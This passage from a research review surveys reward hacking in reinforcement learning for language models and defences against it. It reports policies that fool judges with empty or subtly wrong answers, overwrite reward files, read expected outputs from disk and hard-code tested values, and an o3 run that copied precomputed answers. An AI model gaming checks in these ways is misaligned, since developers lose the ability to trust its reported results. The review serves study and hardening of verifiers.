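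TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker has wrongly rejected. It runs only on rejected answers, so it adds just 6% to the time per training step. With TinyV, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for one policy and 2.8 for another.

| Benchmark | Gain for Qwen2.5-7B (points) | Gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (points) |
|---|---|---|
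| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH-500 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.8 | −1.0 |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which the same team built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The team also chose training questions on which the rule-based checker made mistakes, so the benefit on ordinary maths data is probably smaller.

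This kind of second check can't remove the first checker's false positives, and it adds some of its own. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. Even a low rate matters on hard problems. Suppose a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and the rule-based checker accepts 80% of its correct answers and no wrong ones. If a second check raises the 80% to 95% but also accepts 2% of wrong answers, about 29% of all accepted answers will be wrong.

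### Accuracy offline and value as a reward

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second check. The policy's best average on six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. They then fine-tuned the checking model to judge answers. It now recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

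The fine-tuned checker was worse as a reward. The policy learned to write answers that fooled it, and the policy's best average was only 55.6%. Huang and colleagues used simple tricks, such as empty characters and garbled text, to easily fool every checker they tested that writes out reasoning before its verdict. Checkers that output only a verdict were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no hacking.

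The verdict-only checkers in *xVerify* (2025) are also far more accurate than Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker. On a fixed test set, the larger versions gave the right verdict about 97% of the time, compared with 66% for Math-Verify. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the reward gained only 0.8 points.

Part of the explanation is that the 66% includes multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify handles badly. On maths alone, the figures are about 96% and 87%. The test set also contains answers from many models in many formats, while a policy in training can learn the one format its checker can parse. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. After that, a checker that can parse other formats offers little further benefit.

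A better checker should therefore help most when reformatting isn't enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports this. It compared three checkers as rewards for the same small model and found that a strong language-model checker mattered much more when the training answers were hard to check.

Sometimes it is easier to repair the tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, fixing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's experiment removes about half of the wrongly rewarded code. The Qwen Team discarded programming tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and its trained model then scored higher on two of three SWE-bench variants and about the same on the third. Faulty tasks were especially common among those the model never solved, so selecting the hardest tasks may mean selecting faulty ones.

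### Attacking a verifier before training

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program many strange inputs to see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers. Its software generates responses that are wrong in known ways and runs each through both the verifier under test and a stricter one. A response that only the verifier under test accepts is a possible exploit for the developer to inspect. For the Fibonacci tests, a simple rule such as "hard-code the tested values" would produce the 55 program before training began.

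Ray wrote several verifiers with common bugs. One maths checker took the first number in a response as the answer and accepted 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this rate to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero. A check for contradictory answers did not lower the rate.

Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted ten of 60 wrong responses. All ten mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer, so whether they count as errors depends on the task's rules. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct responses, though it could read fewer formats. A validator for structured data also accepted no wrong responses, but only because it couldn't read any of the 80 it received. Developers should therefore record how many responses a verifier can read as well as how many it accepts.

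Ray planted most of these bugs, wrote the strict verifiers to catch them, and did not train a language model. This kind of fuzzing finds only errors that resemble an attack someone thought of. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses language models to invent the attacks. One agent tries to earn full marks without doing the task, a second changes the verifier to block the trick, and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. The cycle repeats, so the attacker has to find a new trick each time.

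The third agent matters because repairs often make the tests too strict. In Rajan's study, most of the extra tests that a language model wrote rejected the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi report fixing nine of Rajan's 11 hackable tasks for $3.60 with an automatic loop that checks each repair.

### Graders that the policy cannot reach

Better tests don't help if the agent can rewrite them or read the answers. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, treats all code from the agent as potentially hostile. It grades a copy of the agent's files in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own software. The grader rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward. During development, the team attacked its own graders and fixed the weaknesses it found.

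| Attack | Result before the repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrites the reward file | Full marks | The score travels through a channel the agent can't write to |
| A program reads the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Only the administrator account can read the outputs |
| A program stores its outputs and returns them when inputs repeat | 194-fold speedup, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution | The inputs change on every timed call |
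| A setting turns off warnings about outdated code | Warning check passed | The grader captures warnings inside the running program |

Stored outputs are of little use if the grader generates its inputs after the agent has finished. Suppose the Fibonacci verifier picked n at random from 0 to 90 for each test. The 55 program would be right for only three of the 91 values, so it would almost never pass five tests. But the grader would then need a trusted program, or some other way to find the right output for each new input.

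The Qwen Team removes each project's later history, which contains the fix, as Epoch AI does when it runs SWE-bench Verified. It also turns off network access when a task doesn't need it. Some of its agents still found finished solutions, so the team added behaviour monitoring.

Thaman tested 13 models to measure how much such precautions help. The ordinary version of the environment left grading scripts and related files accessible to the agent, as many public benchmarks do. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight.

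Thaman then restricted file access, protected the grading code, randomised intermediate results and checked each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Protecting the grading code reduced the exploit rate by 41.5% on its own, and restricting file access reduced it by 36.9%.

The 0.8% is a lower bound because the detector recognises only known kinds of exploit. These models weren't being trained, and training gives a policy many more chances to find a remaining loophole. Cheating also rose for all 13 models when Thaman made the honest work harder without adding loopholes, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate going from 13.9% to 22.3%. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

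### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake, they can correct each reward in the same way as a benchmark score, so that it is right on average:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. An accepted response then gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Correct responses average 1 (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14), and wrong ones average zero.

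Applying this correction directly to the rewards has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the rescaling. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the correction after these steps. The corrected update is right on average for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but only approximately right for GRPO, because the variation in the true rewards has to be estimated.

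With fixed error rates, dividing by J multiplies every Dr. GRPO update by the same number, here 1.43. The correction restores the size of the average update but does not identify which accepted responses are wrong. Egashira and colleagues describe a related correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

That related method needs only the false-negative rate, which the software can estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when researchers planted errors that depended on the answer's format. With real rule-based checkers, corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. With learned reward models, they raised maths scores by up to 6.7 points, after the researchers estimated the error rates from labelled examples.

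These corrections fail when the verifier's errors match the model's own mistakes. Suppose 20% of the answer keys contain the model's most common wrong answer, and the verifier makes no errors on the other 80% of problems. On the problems with wrong keys, the verifier accepts the common mistake and rejects every correct answer, so J is negative. A correction based on the average error rates strengthens the training updates on all the problems, including the updates that reinforce the mistake.

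Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that proposed improvements to the algorithm did no better than basic GRPO on noisy data. Gupta and Joshi add that one correction failed even with the true error rates. Zhu and Kang also found correct answers mixed into the data of some earlier experiments that had seemed to show models could learn from entirely wrong answer keys. In their own tests on turning questions into database queries, real human errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Rechecking the answer keys was the only remedy that worked.

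### Occasional use of an oracle

Developers who can't run an accurate verifier at every training step might run one at some steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their decimal sums by alternating the flawed verifier with an oracle that was always right. Using the oracle every ten steps was mostly enough to overcome verifier errors that would otherwise have made accuracy level off too early, so training took longer but reached much better accuracy. With errors that would have destroyed the model's skill, using the oracle every ten steps only slightly slowed the collapse, while using it every two steps prevented it.

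In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger that fooled the flawed verifier but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every rollout, so the advantages at its steps were all zero and the policy learned only from the steps that used the oracle.

The cost depends on the quality of the available oracle. These runs had 500 steps of 256 rollouts, so using the oracle every ten steps takes 12,800 verdicts, and every two steps takes 64,000. At $50 per verdict, that would cost $640,000 or $3.2 million. A developer would also have to guess in advance which kind of error the verifier makes, because that determines how often the oracle is needed.

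### The price of staying close

A KL penalty limits optimisation by reducing the reward as the policy moves away from its starting model, but it can make the effects of random verifier errors permanent. In the idealised policy that Li and colleagues consider, training multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(J/β). If the starting model is correct 5% of the time and β is 0.2, a perfect verifier (J = 1) produces a policy that is correct about 89% of the time. With J at 0.4, the policy is correct about 28% of the time, and further training doesn't help.

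With β at 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the same policy would be correct more than 99% of the time in either case. So a weak penalty does little to preserve the effects of random errors, but also little to prevent a profitable hack.

### When to stop training

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, so stopping optimisation at the right moment would have avoided most of the decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this pattern geometrically and derive a rule for when to stop.

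Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct programs and all hacks. The policy starts with 20% correct programs, 10% hacks and 70% failures. These shares define a point in a triangle whose corners represent always writing a correct program, always hacking and always failing. The proxy reward and the true reward each increase fastest in a fixed direction in this triangle, and the two directions are about 71° apart. Because this angle is less than 90°, moving in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest also raises the true reward.

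The steepest path adds two points of hacks for every point of correct programs. When no failures remain, the policy is at an edge of the triangle, with 43% correct programs and 57% hacks. The proxy reward is then 0.91 and can still rise to 1, but only as hacks replace all the correct programs. The share of correct programs therefore rises and then falls because the policy has to change direction at the edge, even though neither reward changes.

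The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two uphill directions. Training stops when the policy's direction of travel is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's uphill direction. In the example, θ is 19°, so the threshold is 71°. Moving along the edge would take the policy 79° away from the proxy's uphill direction, so training stops when the policy reaches the edge, where the share of correct programs is highest.

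Karwowski and colleagues proved that the rule prevents the true reward from falling, and tested it in small simulated environments. For tasks with many steps, each coordinate measures how often the policy takes a given action in a given situation. A language model has far too many possible responses to calculate these angles directly. Choosing θ also requires knowing the true reward, and a developer who sets it too high will stop training too early.

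### A penalty on the states visited

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reference policy whose behaviour is ordinary enough that the proxy and true rewards are correlated. In their definition, reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. They derive a guaranteed minimum for the improvement:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

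Here r is the correlation under the reference policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of its reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy changes how often each combination of situation and action occurs.

If r is 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 with χ² at 0.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. If further training raises the proxy gain to 0.55 but χ² to 1, the minimum drops to −0.06, so the true reward may have fallen. Training can maximise this minimum by subtracting a penalty based on √χ² from the proxy reward.

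This penalty is much harsher on rare behaviour than the usual KL penalty is. If a policy always writes the 55 program, which the starting model writes once in a thousand attempts, the KL divergence is 6.9 and √χ² is about 32. If the policy always writes a program that the starting model writes half the time, the figures are 0.7 and 1.

The penalty proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues also counts the situations that an action leads to. An agent that opens a file of answers may differ from an honest one by a single command, but everything it sees afterwards is different. In four realistic settings, including RLHF, they found that their penalty prevented hacking better than the KL penalty. But it penalises an honest solution just as heavily if the reference policy rarely finds it, so it suits tasks where the reference policy is already fairly good.

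### Shorter horizons

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards early actions for later success, so a policy can learn to set up a hack in one step and exploit it in a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this incentive by rewarding each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later.

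In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a function and then wrote the function, which had to pass those tests. Ordinary training encouraged tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, a judge rated the tests when the model wrote them, and the reward for the tests didn't depend on whether the code later passed. Weak tests therefore brought no benefit unless the judge rated them highly.

MONA's drawback is that the policy can't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. If a model writes the whole Fibonacci program in one response, the 55 program still gets full reward.

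### Fixed and changing verifiers

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward keeps working as the policy gets stronger, and that "verification must co-evolve with the generator". A verifier checks only part of what people want, and a stronger policy is better at finding what the verifier misses. In the team's run without a monitor, the test pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of solutions free of suspicious behaviour fell sharply.

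That is good evidence that one fixed set of tests stopped being enough. The theorem the team cites from Skalse and colleagues doesn't establish its stronger claim that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence" of continued optimisation. False positives didn't grow in Zhang's experiments, and a fixed invariance check kept Helff and colleagues' model from reward hacking throughout training. Both studies used small models, so they don't show what a much stronger policy would do.

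The claim is most convincing for programming, where people can't list everything they want. It is weakest for a theorem with a correct formal statement, because even a stronger prover can't satisfy a sound proof checker without proving the theorem. Developers still have to fix bugs found in the software, as Lean's developers did. The Qwen Team also counts a verifier as outgrown when every rollout passes, but in that case the verdicts may all be right and the policy may only need harder tasks.

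The team updated its monitor during training but compared this only with having no monitor, so the results don't show how much the updates helped. A better test would update the monitor in one run, freeze it in another and audit both. Changing the verifier also makes rewards from different stages of training hard to compare, so developers need at least one fixed test that isn't part of the reward.

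Direct evidence on most of these defences is scarce. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Their count doesn't include the training runs by Baker and colleagues, the Qwen Team, or Wong and colleagues. They also found no defence shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Of the 46 studies they surveyed that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so a developer training a different model can't be confident of getting the same results.

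## Tasks without a reliable check

No answer key or test suite can establish whether a short story is good or medical advice is sound. For such tasks, developers take the training signal from a judge's verdict, a score on a written list of criteria, agreement among the policy's own answers, or users' reactions. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, with exact matching for questions that have one correct answer and a strong judge model for open-ended ones. All of these substitutes have improved models on some tasks, but they also make mistakes that training can reinforce. Those mistakes are harder for developers to notice without an exact check to compare the reward with.

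### Judges

Unlike rule-based maths checkers, judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. If the judge had the same error rates on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, about 88% of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

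Some judges approve responses with no content. Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. A policy trained against such a judge can learn to stop doing the task. In one training run, 94% of the outputs became the same stock phrase. In another experiment, five of ten runs on competition maths collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

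Researchers then hardened a judge by fine-tuning it on examples that had fooled it. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses across two datasets happened again. But a new search still found empty responses that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Nobody has repeated the test with other pairs of policy and judge.

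Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use exposure to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit. Exposure is how often the starting policy writes a given kind of response multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose 2% of the starting policy's responses are of one empty kind that the judge accepts 60% of the time, and 1% are of another that it accepts 90% of the time. The exposures are 1.2% and 0.9%, so the policy would be expected to exploit the first kind, even though the judge is more likely to accept a response of the second kind.

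Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of response that took hold first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems, where an accepted fake response is often the only success in its group and so gets a large advantage. However, Lyu and colleagues had taught the policy to write these responses before the runs. Without that preparation, their 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never produced one, and no exploitation occurred in 300 steps.

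### Convincing wrong answers

A policy can also fool a judge with work that looks normal. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths using judges that saw the problem and solution but no reference answer. The table shows how a 0.5-billion-parameter policy did on 200 new problems before and after 150 training steps.

| Judge used as the reward | Answers the judge accepted (%) | Answers that were correct (%) |
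|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

In one accepted answer, a larger policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The answer doesn't look like a trick, so a search for empty or repetitive responses would miss it.

This small policy didn't improve detectably even when Wang rewarded true correctness, so the 7B judge may not have caused the flat result in the last row. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy is a better test because it gained 5.4 points from rewards for true correctness, but it made no detectable gain with any of the judges. Better judges limited the damage, but the strongest one still ended up accepting about half of the policies' wrong answers.

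### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with many small ones. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give five points for listing warning signs, three for a safe dose and two for clear language. The judge might give credit for warning signs that the response never listed. The rubric might also have no criterion that penalises false statements, and then even a perfect judge would give full marks to a response that meets all three criteria but adds a dangerous false statement.

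Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. At regular checkpoints, they listed the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the previous checkpoint. They called a credit wrong if three leading models from different companies all rejected it.

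The share of new medical credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training under the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. The mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many.

The rubric remained flawed even with a strong judge. When the three leading models compared responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained medical model's to the untrained one's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

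Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. In their rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test it by reweighting the rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once and used models, not doctors, to make the comparisons.

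### Changing the rubric during training

Changing a rubric during training might make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. All the responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps GRPO's comparison within the group fair.

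A stronger judge that never supplied the reward graded the model every 20 steps. With the full rubric, the model's score on science questions peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8%, also near step 200, and fell to about 53%. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Ending either run at step 200 would have helped far more than dropping criteria did, and the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token, would have been needed only for the periodic checks.

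### Auditing a learned reward

Adversarial reward auditing looks for a reward's weaknesses before the real training begins. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that trains two models against each other. A language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's responses from good ones by reading the reward model's internal activity.

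The Auditor then stays fixed while a new policy trains on

adjusted reward = reward × (Auditor's probability that the response is genuine)^γ

where γ sets how harsh the adjustment is. With γ at 1, a response that scores 8 but has only a 10% chance of being genuine gets 0.8. The formula needs positive rewards to work as intended, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero would help the hack.

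On programming tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training produced gamed solutions 56.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses reduced this to 32.3%, and using the Auditor reduced it to 18.4%, which is still well above the 3.8% measured before reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved on held-out tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. GPT-4 also counted the gamed solutions, so these figures leave out any gaming it failed to recognise.

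Unlike the probes Wong and colleagues tested, the Auditor reads a separate, fixed model, so a policy can't avoid detection by changing its own internal activity. It can still avoid detection by changing what it writes, including by using hacks the Hacker never tried.

### Majority votes

A policy can supply its own reward. In the most common method, the software samples several answers to a question, treats the most frequent one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

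The two figures are compatible because most wrong answers don't match the wrong majority. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the policy answers 7, 7, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 20. The majority answer is 7, so the software wrongly rewards the two 7s. But it correctly gives nothing to the other six answers, so six of the eight rewards are right. When the majority is correct, every reward is right. To reach 92% overall, the rewards only have to be right about 87% of the time when the majority is wrong.

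The 92% makes the method look safer than it is, because the errors fall on the answers that training reinforces. In the example, GRPO gives each answer of 7 an advantage of +1.73 and every other answer −0.58. If one of the eight answers had been 12, training would have made that answer less likely.

Majority voting can still work well for a while. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2% when the model trained this way on a small set of questions. On large training sets, every self-generated reward that one study examined eventually led to collapse, within roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Average accuracy can also hide losses. Across three models in another study, 21.6% of problems went from solvable to unsolved and 0.7%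 went the other way, although average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation for the collapse. The votes on every problem reinforce a habit that affects all answers, such as a preference for a certain number or format, while only a single problem's votes reinforce what the model learns about that problem. The shared habit therefore gains an advantage as the training set grows, which would explain why collapse gets worse with more problems. Removing the shared part of the update prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This resembles the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, where an error shared by all problems spread and separate errors died out.

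A little outside checking fixes most of this. When researchers accepted a majority answer only if the Lean proof checker confirmed it, three models did about as well across nine benchmarks as they did after training on the true answers. In one case, the average was 35.40 with Lean and 35.56 with the true answers. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random. Even a poor checker can help. One whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time improved results when used to weight votes, but worsened them when used to discard answers.

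These repairs work in mathematics, where outside checks are available, but they help less with essays, where there may be no majority answer to confirm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) acknowledges that researchers haven't settled when voting works without an outside check.

### The probability of a reference answer

Many questions in law, medicine or chemistry have a known answer that a program can't easily recognise when it is worded differently. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriFree, a method that avoids this problem. The policy writes its reasoning, and the software then replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning.

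Suppose that after some reasoning about the sum of the primes below 20, the policy would answer "77" 60% of the time. An exact-match checker would give a reward of 1 for "77" and 0 for anything else, which averages 0.6. VeriFree uses the 60% probability itself as the reward. If there is only one way to write the correct answer, both methods have the same expected reward, and VeriFree's updates are less noisy because they don't depend on which answer the policy samples.

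On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a specialised model as the verifier raised it to 65.9%. For two smaller models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. VeriFree is about as good as a model-based verifier on this test, and it has no verifier model that the policy could learn to exploit.

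Rewarding the probability of the reference answer produces the same false negatives as exact matching. If the reference is "8/5", reasoning that leads the policy to write "1.6" gets little reward. Long answers are a bigger obstacle, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53, but a 300-token answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens. A related method, RLPR, rewards the average token probability, which avoids the shrinking product but still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

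### Using the product and listening to users

Using finished software can reveal more than reading its code. The Qwen Team applied this idea to web pages in *The Verification Horizon*. Judges given only code and screenshots rewarded needlessly long code, and the policy learned to write more of it. The team then built a judge that plans clicks and other actions, runs them in a browser, and grades a recording of the result. With this judge as the reward, test scores were higher and the code didn't keep getting longer.

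The team also used the interactive judge to pick the best of four attempts and fine-tuned a model on its choices. The model's score on a benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84, which is better evidence of improvement than a higher score from the judge itself would be.

An earlier judge with a rubric ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human annotators did, but its verdicts matched theirs in only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain some of the disagreement. GRPO depends on comparing individual responses, so a judge that ranks models well enough for a leaderboard may still provide a poor reward.

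For everyday programming, the Qwen Team used reactions from engineers at its company. A language model labelled 125,528 recorded sessions by looking for signs of approval or disapproval, such as a demand to undo a change. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the users' messages were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. The team trained directly on the labelled sessions, making approved work more likely and rejected work less likely. It didn't build a reward model from them because it expected a stronger policy to exploit one.

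This raised the score on a private benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, compared with plain imitation of the same sessions. The experiment shows that user feedback is informative, but not how reliable it would be as a live reward, because the policy wasn't generating new attempts for users to judge. Users also can't object to a fault they haven't noticed, such as a security hole that stays hidden for months.

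The hardest case was building whole programs from a description. The team had an agent inspect and test each program, but the agent read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, and made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but even more detailed instructions lowered the rate to 59.6%.

Fine-tuning on 9,139 programs that this agent rated highly gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Using all 19,050 programs without the agent gave 24.8. The agent's ratings therefore helped mainly when the amount of training was limited. The team didn't use them as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy could have learned to exploit the agent's mistakes.

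### New abilities or relocated errors

The strongest recent case that reinforcement learning can go beyond checkable tasks comes from work on writing fiction. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Their method relies on the asymmetry behind verifier's law, because picking the better of two stories is easier than writing it. The judge compares the stories in a group two at a time on one criterion, and each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Every 100 steps, the method adds a new criterion and gives it half the weight.

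With a fixed rubric, the trained model's win rate against the untrained model levelled off at around 55% to 65%. With the changing criteria, it reached about 75% by step 1,300. Human readers preferred the trained model in 70.5% of comparisons. This looks like a real improvement, because readers' preferences are close to the true objective for fiction and the readers had no part in the training. The reward couldn't have shown this improvement, because each win for one story in a group is a loss for another, which keeps the group's average reward at one half regardless of the stories' quality.

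The same method also improved results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with rubrics written by doctors. That gain is harder to interpret because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a medical model can score better on a rubric while its answers get worse overall.

Other results suggest that better rewards can move errors to where researchers are less likely to look. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies hacked ordinary judges of every size. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict learned to fool even the stronger model that served as the reference, so their high scores from that model made the problem look solved. These policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark graded by a language model.

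Which account is right depends largely on who or what confirms the improvement. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a trade-off between how easily a reward scales and how independent its evidence is. The fiction readers and the tests in SWE-bench were independent of the rewards, so the gains they confirmed count as extensions of reinforcement learning. A higher score from another language model is weaker evidence, especially if the two models make similar mistakes.

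Even an independent check can miss the damage if it reports only averages. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, which shows that it had retained most of the capitals.

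This didn't show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate, because the model refused less often on other subjects. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, since the judges were uncertain about the same things. Rewarding agreement with the untrained model's own most common answer worked much better. Training this way earned nearly the same true reward as training with an answer key, and the model still answered about nine in ten of the questions on capitals it was able to name. The votes came from a fixed model and training lasted only 120 steps, which probably helped avoid the collapse seen in longer runs. Yue and Vance found the lost capitals only because they tested capitals separately, using answers that didn't come from the judge.
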